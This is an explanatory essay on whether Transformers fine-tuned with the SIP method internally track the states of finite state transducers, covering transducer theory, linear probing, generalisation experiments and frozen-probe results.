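# Do fine-tuned neural networks track the states of a finite state transducer they were never shown?

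## Transducers, hidden representations and probes

A finite state transducer (FST) is an abstract machine that rewrites strings. It reads an input one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of internal states and writing output as it goes. Computational linguists have long used FSTs to turn spellings into pronunciations or inflected words into dictionary forms. In *Compact Representations by Finite-State Transducers*, Mohri stored the pronunciations of about 480,000 French words in one transducer with some 47,000 states.

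A transducer's states can be inspected directly, but a neural network that has learned the same rewriting from examples contains only numbers. Whether those numbers amount to the transducer's states is an old question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the work of Giles and colleagues (1992), who described the inner workings of recurrent networks as finite state automata, among the forerunners of current interpretability research. In *SIP*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023) trained a network to imitate transducers from their descriptions, then fine-tuned it on examples from new transducers without descriptions. They could still read the new transducers' states from the network's activations. How much this result establishes depends on what we mean by a state and by tracking it.

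### A machine that deletes leading zeros

Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, define a transducer by an input alphabet Σ, an output alphabet Γ, a finite set of states Q, a start state in Q, a set F of final states, and a transition relation δ. In a transition from p to r labelled σ:ρ, the machine reads σ in state p, writes ρ and goes to r. The output ρ may be the empty string, written ε. The transducer maps an input to an output if some path of transitions from the start state to a final state has labels that spell the input on one side and the output on the other. Details vary between authors; for instance, Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, allow several start states.

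One of the examples in Lindemann and colleagues is a machine with two states that deletes the leading zeros of a number. Take the alphabet to be 0, 1 and 2. The machine starts in q0. As long as it reads 0 there, it writes nothing and stays. When it reads a 1 or a 2 it copies the symbol and moves to q1, where it copies everything, zeros included, and never leaves. On the input 0021 it runs like this:

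| Symbol read | State before | Written | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q0 | nothing | q0 |
| 0 | q0 | nothing | q0 |
| 2 | q0 | 2 | q1 |
| 1 | q1 | 1 | q1 |

The output is 21, and the states before the four symbols are q0, q0, q0, q1. State tracking means computing this sequence of states. (The choice of final states matters only for strings of zeros. If both states are final, 000 has the empty string as its output; if only q1 is final, 000 has no output at all.)

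A transducer's state is its only memory of what it has read. The leading-zeros machine stores only whether a non-zero symbol has appeared, not how many zeros it has dropped. Other tasks need far more memory. Lindemann and colleagues mention deleting repeated characters, so that dabacd becomes dabc. For an alphabet of n characters, a transducer needs 2ⁿ states to do this, one for every set of characters that may already have occurred.

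A transducer is deterministic if it has a single start state, never moves without reading a symbol, and has at most one transition for each pair of state and symbol. It is functional if it pairs each input with at most one output. Every deterministic transducer is functional, but some functional transducers are not deterministic. Lindemann and colleagues give an example that replaces each 0 with a 1 if the string ends in 1, and with a 2 if it ends in 2, so 001 becomes 111 and 002 becomes 222. At the first 0, the machine has more than one possible transition, and the last symbol determines which one is on the accepting path. Its state partway through the string therefore depends on symbols it has not yet read. In a deterministic transducer, the symbols already read determine the state, so "the state before this symbol" is well defined.

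### When two prefixes lead to the same state

Many different machines compute the same function. Suppose we replace q1 with two states that both copy every symbol, and the machine alternates between them. The new machine has three states and still deletes leading zeros, but nobody could detect the extra state from inputs and outputs. Nothing in training on inputs and outputs alone requires a network to represent it either. So a fair test of state tracking needs the minimal transducer, which is the one with the fewest states for the given function.

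Its states have a definition that mentions no machine at all. D'Agostino and Paradiso (2026), in *Finite-State Transducers in the Wheeler Setting*, set it out, following Choffrut. Let f be the function from inputs to outputs. For a prefix α, let f̂(α) be the longest string with which every output f(αβ) begins, whatever the continuation β. This is the part of the output that α already settles. Two prefixes α and α′ are then equivalent if, for every continuation β,

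f(αβ) with f̂(α) removed from its front = f(α′β) with f̂(α′) removed from its front,

where either both sides exist or neither does. In words: once one sets aside the output that each prefix has already settled, every continuation gets the same treatment.

In the leading-zeros task, no output is settled after the prefix 00, since 001 gives 1 and 002 gives 2, so f̂(00) is empty. After the prefix 2, the output must begin with 2. When both prefixes are followed by 01, the string 0001 gives 1, and the string 201 gives 201, which leaves 01 once the settled 2 is removed. The remainders 1 and 01 differ, so 00 and 2 belong to different states. The prefixes 2 and 0012 are equivalent, because after either of them the machine copies whatever follows. Comparing all prefixes this way gives two classes. Prefixes made only of zeros, including the empty prefix, form q0, and the rest form q1.

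D'Agostino and Paradiso show that a deterministic transducer for f exists if and only if the number of classes is finite. They also show that if some transducer for f reaches the same state after two prefixes, those prefixes are equivalent. The function that copies the last symbol over the zeros has infinitely many classes. After n zeros, none of the output is determined yet, and if the continuation is 1, the output must be n + 1 ones. Each n therefore needs its own state, so no deterministic transducer with finitely many states can compute this function.

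Mohri's procedure for finding the minimal machine shows why the definition has to strip off the settled output. Suppose that after reading a, a machine has written nothing and is in state p, from which b writes xy and ends the string. After reading c, it has written z and is in state r, from which b writes y and ends the string. The transitions on b have different labels, b:xy and b:y, only because the machine delays output that is already certain. Mohri first moves each piece of output to the earliest transition at which it is certain, so a now writes xy, c writes zy, and b writes nothing in either state. After that, p and r are identical, and the ordinary method for minimising automata merges them.

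Even in the minimal machine, the names of the states are arbitrary. Swapping the names q0 and q1 throughout changes neither the shape of the graph nor the function the machine computes. An experimenter may adopt a convention, such as numbering the start state 0, but examples of inputs and outputs don't reveal it. If a network has learned a four-state machine from examples, its "state 2" may be the experimenter's "state 3". Comparing the two requires a state relabelling, a one-to-one matching between the two sets of numbers, and four states have 24 possible relabellings.

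### What a Transformer computes for each symbol

A Transformer is a neural network that turns each token of a string (here a token can be a single character) into a vector and then recomputes all the vectors together, layer after layer. The vector for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden representation. At the bottom it reflects only the token and its position. Information about other tokens comes in through attention. The network computes from each vector a query, a key and a value. If s_ij is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, then position i receives the weighted average

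Σ_j a_ij v_j, with weights a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),

where v_j is the value at position j. The formula for the weights is the softmax function. It turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

The Transformers most relevant here have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input at once, and each position can attend to all positions to its left and right. The decoder produces the output one symbol at a time, attending to its output so far and to the encoder's final vectors.

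A Transformer encoder is structured very differently from a transducer. Recurrent networks, an older design, are more similar because they compute the vector after each symbol from that symbol and the previous vector, much as a transducer finds its next state. A Transformer encoder instead computes the vectors for all positions in parallel, using the same number of layers however long the string is. If it represents the state before the thirtieth symbol, it did not compute that state by updating a single memory one symbol at a time.

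Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct output more probable. Pre-training is a long first round of training on broad data. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round that starts from the pre-trained weights and uses examples of one task. It may change every weight, so a fact about the activations before fine-tuning may no longer hold afterwards.

### Reading a state with a linear probe

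Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed to examine a network's layers with small classifiers that they called probes. To read a transducer's state, one collects the hidden representation h of each token, labels it with the state before that token, and trains a classifier of the form

softmax(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row and b has one number for each state, so the result is a probability for every state. Training chooses W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct state. With only two states, the probe splits the space of vectors with a flat boundary and predicts q0 on one side and q1 on the other.

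Training a probe leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which measure at many places without changing what they measure. They also note that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses notation that separates the model from the probe: f is the original model, f_l(x) is its representation of the input x at layer l, and g is the probe, which maps f_l(x) to the property of interest. The reported accuracy always depends on both g and f_l.

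The probe g is linear because a powerful enough classifier, given the whole input string, could run the transducer itself, and its success would tell us nothing about the network. The string already determines the state, and no layer can add information about the input. Layers do change how easy that information is to use, and a linear probe measures how well a linear function can recover the state. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and ease of use with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person of the danger.

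### Four claims about tracking the state

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes a string as a sequence of updates, each of which moves a system from one state to the next. The statement that a network "tracks the state" of such a system can mean at least four things:

1. The decoding claim: a probe can read the state from the hidden representations.
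2. The updating claim: from one symbol to the next, the decoded state changes as the transitions require, whatever string came before.
3. The dependence claim: the network's output depends on its representation of the state.
4. The algorithm claim: the network finds the states as the transducer does, step by step, each from the one before.

Decoding is the weakest of these, because a probe can sometimes succeed on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network whose input depended on two hidden quantities. Once its layers were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the quantities about as well when the weights were random as when they were trained. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, consider a decodable state interesting only if no equally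 simple function can read it directly from the input or from the output. The leading-zeros machine is useful for explaining terms but would be a poor choice for an experiment, because it does badly on both conditions. A linear classifier given the whole string can find the state by counting the non-zero symbols to the left. The output also reveals the state, since the machine is in q1 exactly when it has already written something.

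For a deterministic transducer, a probe that was right at every position of every string would establish both the decoding claim and the updating claim. In practice, probes make mistakes, and experimenters test them on samples. On the input 00212, a probe that answers q0, q0, q0, q1, q0 is right four times out of five, but its answers describe a move from q1 back to q0 that the machine cannot make. Good average accuracy can hide many such errors. It can also hide a dependence on how the machine reached its state, if the probe does well on familiar strings and badly on new combinations of the same transitions. Li and colleagues leave updating out of their definition, which requires a network to represent the current state but not to model how an action would change it.

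Neither claim implies that the network uses the state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between available and causally used information well established, and Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a layer consists of two blocks of numbers, one of which contains the state, and all later layers read only the other block. A probe will find the state, but the state will have no effect on the output. To test whether the output depends on the state, one has to intervene by changing the activations and see whether the output changes. For example, the leading-zeros machine is in q0 before it reads the second 0 of 0021. If the network's representation at that point were changed to stand for q1, a network that relied on it should copy that 0 and write 021 instead of 21. Li and colleagues cite a real example from Radford and colleagues (2017), who found a single neuron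 that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. When they fixed it at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote unfavourable text.

Even if the intervention succeeds, the algorithm claim may still be false. For leading zeros, instead of stepping through the string, a network could check at each position whether any symbol to the left is different from 0. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* groups updates of this sort with variables that a program can set only once, and proves that a single layer of softmax attention can handle them. A network using this check would have the right state at every position and could use it to write the output without computing one state from another. Lindemann and colleagues leave open which algorithm their network uses.

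A failed probe does not refute the algorithm claim either. A network could update its state symbol by symbol and store it in two binary units that are equal for q0 and unequal for q1. No straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a linear probe on these units would fail even though the network was running the transducer.

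## Training a network to imitate transducers, then fine-tuning it without one

SIP stands for Simulation-Induced Prior. A prior, or inductive bias, is a learner's tendency, before it sees any data, to prefer some hypotheses over others that would fit the data equally well. Transformers have little bias towards the kind of rule a transducer expresses. Lindemann and colleagues wanted to add that bias without redesigning the network. They reasoned that a network trained to predict the outputs of thousands of transducers would learn a general way to simulate them, which it could then use when fine-tuned on a new task.

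### Pre-training with a description of the machine

They started from ByT5-small, an encoder-decoder Transformer with 300 million parameters, pre-trained on text in many languages. It reads raw bytes instead of words, which suits tasks that rewrite single characters. They generated 40,000 random deterministic transducers with up to four states and alphabets of 5 to 25 symbols. For each one, they drew five input strings of up to 35 symbols and computed the outputs, which gave 200,000 input-output pairs.

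For every pair, the network receives a description of the machine followed by the input string. The description is a list of vectors, one for each transition. A transition from p to q that reads σ and writes ρ becomes

h = W [emb_State(p); emb_State(q); emb_Symbol(σ); emb_Symbol(ρ); emb_Final(e)].

Each "emb" is a table that holds a learned vector for every state number or symbol, and e records whether q is a final state. The semicolons mean that the five vectors are joined end to end, and the matrix W brings the result to the width of the network's other vectors. The two state vectors have 64 entries each, the two symbol vectors 256 each and the final-state vector 16, so the joined vector has 656. The leading-zeros machine has six transitions, so it would need six such vectors. The vector for reading a 2 in q0 joins the vectors for state 0, state 1, the symbol 2, the symbol 2 again, and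 "final". The start state is always numbered 0.

The training target is only the output string. For the input 0021 the network must produce 21, and the training data never gives the transducer's state at any point in the string. After 20 passes over the data, the network got the whole output right for 98% of strings from transducers that were not in its training set. It cannot have memorised what these transducers do, so it must have learned to use their descriptions. Lindemann and colleagues keep a separate file for new strings from transducers that were in the training set.

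### Fine-tuning with a tunable prefix

A new task usually comes with examples but no transducer to describe. Lindemann and colleagues therefore replace the description with a tunable prefix of 50 vectors. Each vector starts as an average over 32 descriptions from pre-training. Fine-tuning on pairs of inputs and outputs then updates both the prefix and all the network's weights, with a learning rate of 1.0 for the prefix and 0.0003 for the weights. They report that tuning the prefix alone does not work well on tasks unlike those in pre-training.

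In a separate analysis, they tuned only the prefix, so its 50 vectors had to hold everything specific to the task. They compared each learned prefix with the true description of the machine behind the data, and with descriptions of 10,000 other machines that had the same alphabet and number of states. They scored each comparison by the average cosine similarity between vectors under the best pairing of positions, since the order of the transitions has no meaning. The true description scored higher for all five machines they tried, though in one case only by 0.357 to 0.342. When only the prefix is tuned, it does seem to move towards a transition table. In the main experiments the weights change too, so the prefix need not resemble one.

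The gold transducer is the machine that generated a task's data. Fine-tuning never included its transition table, and no stage of training included a sequence of states for any machine. Lindemann (2025), in *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond*, adds that the test machines had not occurred in pre-training. But pre-training included 40,000 transition tables with numbered states, so the network did not have to learn what a state is from strings alone. The main test machines also came from the same random generator as the pre-training machines, and fine-tuning supplied 5,000 examples of each new machine's behaviour.

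### Two tests of generalisation

All the models in the comparison start from the same ByT5 weights, and one is fine-tuned directly from them. "Naive" pre-training uses the same 200,000 pairs as SIP but omits the transducer descriptions. "Set" pre-training trains the network to delete repeated characters. The closest rival to SIP uses task embeddings, which replace the description of each of the 40,000 transducers with 50 vectors specific to that transducer. These vectors start out random and are trained along with the network's weights. Lindemann and colleagues also fine-tuned SIP without the tunable prefix.

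Their first test, iteration generalisation, measures whether a model can handle strings that take a transducer round its cycles more often than the training strings did. The gold transducer visits no state more than three times on any training string, but visits at least one state four or more times on every test string. Under the training limit, a machine with four states can make at most twelve visits, counting the start, so it can read at most eleven symbols. The training strings averaged fewer than five symbols and the test strings about nineteen, so this is largely a test on longer strings.

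The second test withholds combinations of transitions. What a transducer does next depends on its current state and not on how it got there, so a model that works like one should handle a familiar transition after an unfamiliar sequence of earlier transitions. In the leading-zeros machine, for example, the withheld pair could be deleting a 0 in q0 and reading a 2 in q0. Training may then include 0012 and 2201 but not 0021, which uses both. To generate such data, Lindemann and colleagues make two copies of the machine and remove a different one of the two transitions from each. A new start state leads into either copy, and no path leads from one copy to the other. The test strings are those that the original machine accepts and the split machine does not. In their experiments, they withheld up to 20 pairs at once. They chose only transitions that can directly follow each other and excluded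 loops from a state to itself, so the leading-zeros pair would not have qualified.

The table gives the percentage of test strings for which the whole output was right. Each figure summarises five machines with four states.

| Model | Iteration (mean) | Unseen combinations (mean) | Unseen combinations (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP | 94.8 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| SIP without prefix | 84.9 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
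| Task embeddings | 61.3 | 57.3 | 63.1 |
| Set | 44.4 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Naive | 42.6 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| ByT5 | 37.8 | 47.4 | 57.5 |

The naive model was trained on the same outputs as SIP but did little or no better than ByT5, which suggests that exposure to strings of this kind does not explain SIP's lead. However, the naive model was trained for only one pass over the data, because more passes made it worse. Task embeddings help, but much less than descriptions do.

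Lindemann and colleagues report the median for unseen combinations because one machine was an outlier. The five scores have a mean of 73.1% and a median of 93.3%, so the two lowest add up to at most 85.6%, which means SIP got most of the test strings wrong on at least one machine. The pattern recurred when they repeated the experiment with T5-Base, a network about a third smaller, which scored 94.5% on iteration and a mean of 75.4% with a median of 99.5% on unseen combinations. What SIP teaches a network therefore does not carry over to every machine of the kind it trained on.

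### A preference for the smaller machine

Lindemann connects both tests to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that describe the data equally well. When a combination of transitions is missing from the training data, at least two transducers fit those data perfectly, including the original machine and the split machine, with its two copies, that generated the training strings. For leading zeros, the original has two states and six transitions, and the split machine has five states and twelve transitions. The two machines differ only on strings like 0021, which the original turns into 21 and the split machine rejects. A model that outputs 21 has generalised as the smaller machine does.

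The split machine contains a lot of duplication, but removing it does not make the machine as small as the original. The smallest deterministic transducer for the restricted task still needs three states, because it has to distinguish the start of the string, where a 2 may come next, from the position after a leading zero, where it may not. The original machine does not need this distinction.

The argument for iteration is similar. One can unroll a cycle into a chain of duplicate states that permits only a fixed number of rounds. The unrolled machine fits the training strings as well as the original, but its description is longer and it has no path for the test strings.

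*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) points out that one can always fit the training data with a tree-shaped transducer that branches wherever two training inputs diverge. This transducer is perfect on those inputs but does not generalise at all. A preference for a compact transducer therefore has to come from something other than the data, and in SIP's case it evidently comes from the pre-training.

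Lindemann explicitly assumes, however, that the learner has already been restricted to transducers. A network has no such restriction. It could follow the rule "drop a 0 if only zeros stand to its left", which is also short, agrees with the small machine on 0021, and makes no reference to states. The tests can show that a model generalises as the smaller transducer would, but not that the model contains a transducer of any size.

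### Longer strings, larger machines and other tasks

A transducer applies the same rules at every position in a string, however long the string is. To test whether SIP does too, Lindemann and colleagues fine-tuned it on strings of up to 15 symbols and tested it on strings of 40 to 70, beyond the limit of 35 in pre-training. SIP got 69.4% of them right, against 35.2% for task embeddings and 29.3% for ByT5. On strings of 90 to 110 symbols, SIP fell to 3.4%. Lindemann and colleagues suspect that pre-training had not prepared the part of the network that encodes distances between positions for such long strings. More pre-training, on 40,000 transducers with strings of up to 110 symbols, raised SIP's score to 92.8% on strings of 40 to 70 symbols and 81.5% on strings of 90 to 110.

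The advantage over ByT5 also shrinks as the machines grow:

| States in the gold transducer | Iteration: SIP | Iteration: ByT5 | Unseen combinations: SIP | Unseen combinations: ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.8 | 37.8 | 73.1 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 74.3 | 62.6 |
| 7 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 73.2 | 61.9 |
| 10 | 56.9 | 45.7 | 58.0 | 54.1 |

ByT5 does better with five states than with four, which suggests that the choice of machines matters a lot when there are so few, but SIP's decline is still clear. A machine with ten states and 25 symbols can have 250 transitions, so a prefix of 50 vectors is too short to list them one by one as the descriptions in pre-training did.

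The output of a non-deterministic transducer for a given symbol can depend on symbols further to the right. Lindemann and colleagues built five such transducers, with 21 states each, from pairs of automata. One automaton reads the string from left to right, the other from right to left, and the states of both determine what to write for each symbol. ByT5 scored 83.4% on iteration and 83.1% on unseen combinations. SIP reached 87.8% and 90.0%, although its pre-training included only deterministic transducers. Further pre-training on non-deterministic ones raised these scores to 89.5% and 91.2%, slightly higher than after the same amount of extra training on deterministic ones. Tracking a single state from left to right would not be enough for these tasks, so either SIP's pre-training taught the network something more flexible or fine-tuning adapted what it had learned.

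SIP also helped with tasks that no small transducer can do. Lindemann and colleagues took 19 text-editing tasks from a programming competition and gave the models five examples of each. Compact transducers exist for 17 of them. Of the other two, one turns "Jane Doe" into "Doe Jane" and the other turns "John Doe" into "Doe, J." To write the surname first, a transducer has to store the first name, or at least its initial, in its state, which takes a separate state for every possibility. SIP scored 92.4% and 97.2% on these two tasks, compared with 80.3% and 88.2% for task embeddings and 11.8% and 47.2% for ByT5. On the other 17 tasks, task embeddings scored higher than SIP, with 95.7% against 91.6%. If SIP's benefit came only from simulating a small machine for the task at hand, one would expect SIP to have its advantage on the 17 tasks rather than on these two.

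The gains extend to natural data. Given 100 examples of spelling and pronunciation in each of seven languages with little data, SIP averaged 30.6% and ByT5 14.8%. Transducers for this task are usually hundreds of times larger than those in pre-training. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) applies the same method to rules that rearrange syntax trees, again replacing the description with a tunable prefix.

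### From good generalisation to internal states

There is a decent case that a network with these results represents states. During pre-training, the description specifies what to write for a 0 in q0 and for a 0 in q1. To use the right entry, the network has to compute which state applies, or something equivalent. Fine-tuning starts from a network that can already do this. Success on unseen combinations means that the network handles a familiar symbol correctly after a new history, as one would expect if it had reduced that history to a state.

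This inference could be wrong, though. After a recurrent network reads 00 or 2, everything it retains is in a single vector, which must differ between the two cases if the network is to drop the next 0 in one and copy it in the other. A Transformer's decoder can instead attend to the encoder's vectors for every position, so it could compute the right output directly from the earlier symbols, without any vector that represents the state before the current symbol. Correct outputs also don't require the network to represent 00 and 000 alike. It could represent them differently and use a different computation for each to reach the same answer.

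Two networks that track states can produce the same behaviour through different procedures. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained language models to follow sequences of permutations, and found evidence consistent with one algorithm in some models and a different one in others. The paper stresses that the signs it looked for are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) relies more on behaviour, treating success on longer strings as empirical confirmation that a Transformer has learned the underlying algorithm. By that standard SIP's results are mixed. It generalises well from 15 symbols to 70 but hardly at all to 110, unless it has trained at that length. The drop fits a finding in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), where Transformers learned state tracking fairly efficiently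 at one fixed length but needed much more data to handle several lengths at once. A recurrent network applies the same step at every position and so shares what it learns across lengths. Most of SIP's tests used five random machines per setting, and *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* gives a reason for caution about such small samples. It compares two automata with very similar structure, one recognising strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalised to longer strings much better on one than on the other.

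### Narrower classes of machine in phonology

If SIP transfers something about the structure of the transducers it trains on, training on different transducers should produce different biases. Elsner and Black (2026), in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, tested this with classes of transducer that linguists use to describe sound patterns. Most such patterns are local, meaning that what happens to a sound depends on a short window of neighbouring sounds. With a window of two symbols, a transducer needs to store only what the previous symbol implies for the next one. Vowel harmony, in which a vowel adapts to another vowel further off, requires a second class of transducers, which skip every symbol outside a chosen set, called the tier, and apply the window to the rest. Elsner and Black pre-trained one model on 50,000 random local transducers and another on 50,000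 tier-based ones, and compared them with the original SIP model and plain ByT5.

In one experiment, the models learned invented rules that turn a into A after an e. Depending on the rule, the e could be directly before the a, one or two symbols further back, or at any distance. The score is the rate at which a model applies the rule where it should, plus the rate at which it leaves words alone where it should, minus 1. A model that copies everything scores 0. With 20 examples of each relevant environment, the median scores on the rule with unlimited distance were 1.00 for the tier-based model, 0.93 for the original SIP, 0.85 for ByT5 and 0.74 for the local model. Yet the local model did about as well as the other SIP models when exactly two symbols intervened, although that rule also lies outside its training class. The choice of training transducers therefore affected how easily a model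 learned a rule, but did not limit it to rules in its training class.

ByT5 already learned local rules faster than rules with a longer fixed distance before any training on transducers, so the effect was partly a matter of degree. The models' scores were closer on real languages. For Finnish vowel harmony, with 300 training words, the tier-based model scored 0.90 and ByT5 0.86. For the German rule that makes consonants voiceless at the end of a syllable or word, ByT5 did about as well as the original SIP and the tier-based model.

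Elsner and Black suggest that the networks' internal representation involves "some analogue of state tracking", because the networks scored lower on a rule that is also more complicated for a transducer. They compared a rule that changes d to D after an a with one that changes it before an a. With ten examples of each environment, ByT5 had a median score of 1.00 on the first rule and 0.42 on the second, and the local SIP model had 1.00 and 0.83. The second rule is more complicated because a transducer that reads a d cannot write anything until it reads the next symbol. It therefore needs a state in which it is holding back a d, and every transition into or out of that state does something other than copy.

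This is weak evidence that the model tracks states. ByT5's encoder processes both neighbours of the d at once, so the second is available as early as the first. The decoder writes from left to right, which alone might favour rules that depend on what came before. The size of the effect also fits the suggestion poorly. The original SIP model should be the most likely to track a transducer's states, since it was trained on general transducers, but it scored 1.00 on both rules with ten examples. With two examples it scored 0.84 and 0.66, a much smaller gap than the local model's 0.81 and 0.32.

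## Reading the states before and after fine-tuning

Lindemann and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the states in the pre-trained network while it still received each transducer's description. They then froze the probe, fine-tuned the network on new transducers without descriptions, and used the same probe to read the fine-tuned network's activations.

### A probe trained with the description in the input

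In the first stage, the network receives a description and an input string, just as in pre-training. The probe predicts the machine's state before each symbol from that symbol's vector at the encoder's top layer. It also predicts the machine's final state from the vector of the end-of-string token. For the leading-zeros machine and the input 0021, the correct states are 0, 0, 0 and 1 before the four symbols, and 1 at the end.

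Lindemann and colleagues trained the probe in a single pass on activations from 8,000 transducers with five strings each. They gave the labels to the probe but never to the network.

A single probe has to work for all the machines. It can't identify the state from the string alone, because the same string takes different machines through different states. Knowing the machine's behaviour isn't enough either, because swapping the names of states 1 and 2 in a description changes the probe's correct answers but not the machine's outputs. The probe can therefore succeed only if the network's vectors preserve the description's state numbering, which the network doesn't need in order to produce the correct output.

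Lindemann and colleagues tested the probe on transducers that were not in its training data. In the table, a sequence counts as correct only if every state in it is correct.

| Method | Correct states (%) | Correct whole sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SIP | 99.3 | 93.9 |
| Random choice among states with a suitable transition | 68.9 | 17.8 |
| Probe on ByT5 | 42.9 | 8.1 |
| Probe on a random Transformer | 42.5 | 7.1 |

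The main text of the paper gives 7.1% for whole sequences on ByT5, but the appendix gives 8.1% for ByT5 and 7.1% for the random Transformer. The figure in the main text is probably the random Transformer's, used by mistake, and the difference does not affect the conclusions.

The SIP probe's mistakes tend to fall in the same sequences. If the test strings were about as long as those in pre-training, which averaged 15.6 symbols, and mistakes fell at random, about 89% of sequences would have no mistakes. The actual figure is 93.9%, which would mean nearly two mistakes per faulty sequence on average.

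For the two baseline probes, Lindemann and colleagues kept SIP's trained embeddings and its matrix W and replaced only the Transformer. The description enters the network in the same form, but the network has not been trained to use it. An accuracy of 43% is roughly what a probe would get by mostly answering 0, since every machine has a state 0 and starts there. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe did about as well on a random network as on a trained one. Here it does clearly better on the trained network, so the probe cannot work out the states by itself from an arbitrary mixture of description and string.

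The heuristic in the second row uses only the description and the current symbol. It does fairly well because the generator leaves out 40% of the possible transitions in most states, so the current symbol often rules out some states. For the leading-zeros machine, where both states have a transition for every symbol, it would be right half the time.

A heuristic that also used the preceding symbols would be a tougher comparison. Suppose a network used only the last few symbols and traced them from each of a machine's four states, three of which are the wrong starting point. At each symbol, a wrong path survives only if its current state has a transition for that symbol (about two-thirds of the time) and that transition leads somewhere other than the true state (three-quarters of the time). About half the wrong paths therefore drop out at each symbol, so after six symbols the expected number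 left is 3 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.05.

So in a typical random machine, the last six or seven symbols nearly always determine the state. We can't tell from an accuracy of 99.3% whether the network tracks the state from the start of the string or reconstructs it from recent symbols. The leading-zeros machine would be a better test, despite its other faults. After a 2 followed by ten zeros it is in q1, and after eleven zeros it is in q0, although both strings end in the same ten symbols.

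### Does the next state depend on the symbol?

These estimates assume that a random machine's next state depends on the symbol it reads, but the paper is inconsistent about this. In the text, Lindemann and colleagues describe adding at most one transition for each state and symbol, leading to a randomly chosen state. But in the printed pseudocode, the line that draws the next state comes before the loop over symbols, so it runs once per state and all transitions out of a state lead to the same state. The thesis repeats both versions.

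If the pseudocode were literally correct, the result would mean much less. For example, every transition from state 0 might lead to state 2, every transition from 2 to 1, and every transition from 1 back to 0. A machine that started in state 0 would then be in state 2 after any four symbols. The state would depend only on the position in the string, so a network could find it by counting.

The string lengths that Lindemann lists for the iteration tests contradict this reading. Every test string has to visit some state at least four times. If each of four states had only one successor and all four were reachable, the machine would have to pass through them in a fixed order. The quickest way to visit a state four times would be to reach the fourth state and stay there, which takes six symbols. But the shortest test string for four-state machines has four symbols. The shortest strings for machines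 with five, seven and ten states also have four, although the literal pseudocode would require at least seven, nine and twelve.

The longest training string for seven-state machines has 20 symbols. With at most three visits per state, a string that long must visit all seven states three times each. Under the literal pseudocode, this requires the seven states to form a single ring, which a random draw produces less than once in a thousand attempts. Some machines may have lost states when the generator minimised them, but that would make shorter strings possible and does not account for a string of 20 symbols.

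The text therefore seems to be right and the pseudocode wrong. With a probability of 15%, a state gets a single shorthand transition that copies every symbol or changes its case. Drawing the next state once makes sense for this transition because it needs only one target, which may explain where the pseudocode places that line. However, the lengths are indirect evidence and do not establish what the released generation script does.

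### Applying the same probe after fine-tuning

In the second stage, Lindemann and colleagues fine-tuned SIP separately on each of the five iteration tasks with four-state machines, where it got 94.8% of test strings right. They then applied the frozen probe to the fine-tuned networks and compared its predictions with the states of the gold transducer. For each task, they chose the state relabelling with the best average match.

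The table shows the results as confusion matrices, averaged over the five tasks on the test strings. Each row covers the positions where the gold transducer is in one state, and gives the percentage of them that the probe assigned to each state. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on the training strings.

| Gold state | Probe: 0 | Probe: 1 | Probe: 2 | Probe: 3 | Correct in training |
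|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 99.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 92.4 | 3.2 | 91.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 77.7 | 82.7 |

The probe nearly always identifies states 0 and 1 correctly, but it misclassifies state 3 as state 1 in about one case in six. The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned models as capturing the state dynamics "accurately", which fits the results for states 0 and 1 better than those for state 3. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned model "learns" representations similar to the gold transducer, while the thesis makes the slightly weaker claim that it "can learn" them.

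The probe's accuracy, averaged over the four rows, falls only from 93.4% on the training strings to 92.0% on the test strings, although the test strings are about four times as long. The greater length and unfamiliarity of the test strings therefore account for only a small part of the probe's error.

### Why a frozen probe is stronger evidence than a new one

Lindemann and colleagues could instead have trained a new probe on each fine-tuned network, with the gold states as labels. Each probe's training data would then come from a single machine, so the probe could use patterns that don't hold across thousands of machines. For instance, if most transitions that read the letter k lead to state 2, the probe can predict state 2 whenever the vector encodes that the previous symbol was k. A linear probe on vectors of this size has thousands of weights and could combine many such patterns. It might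 then do well because it had learned facts about the machine from the labels, rather than because the network represents the machine's states.

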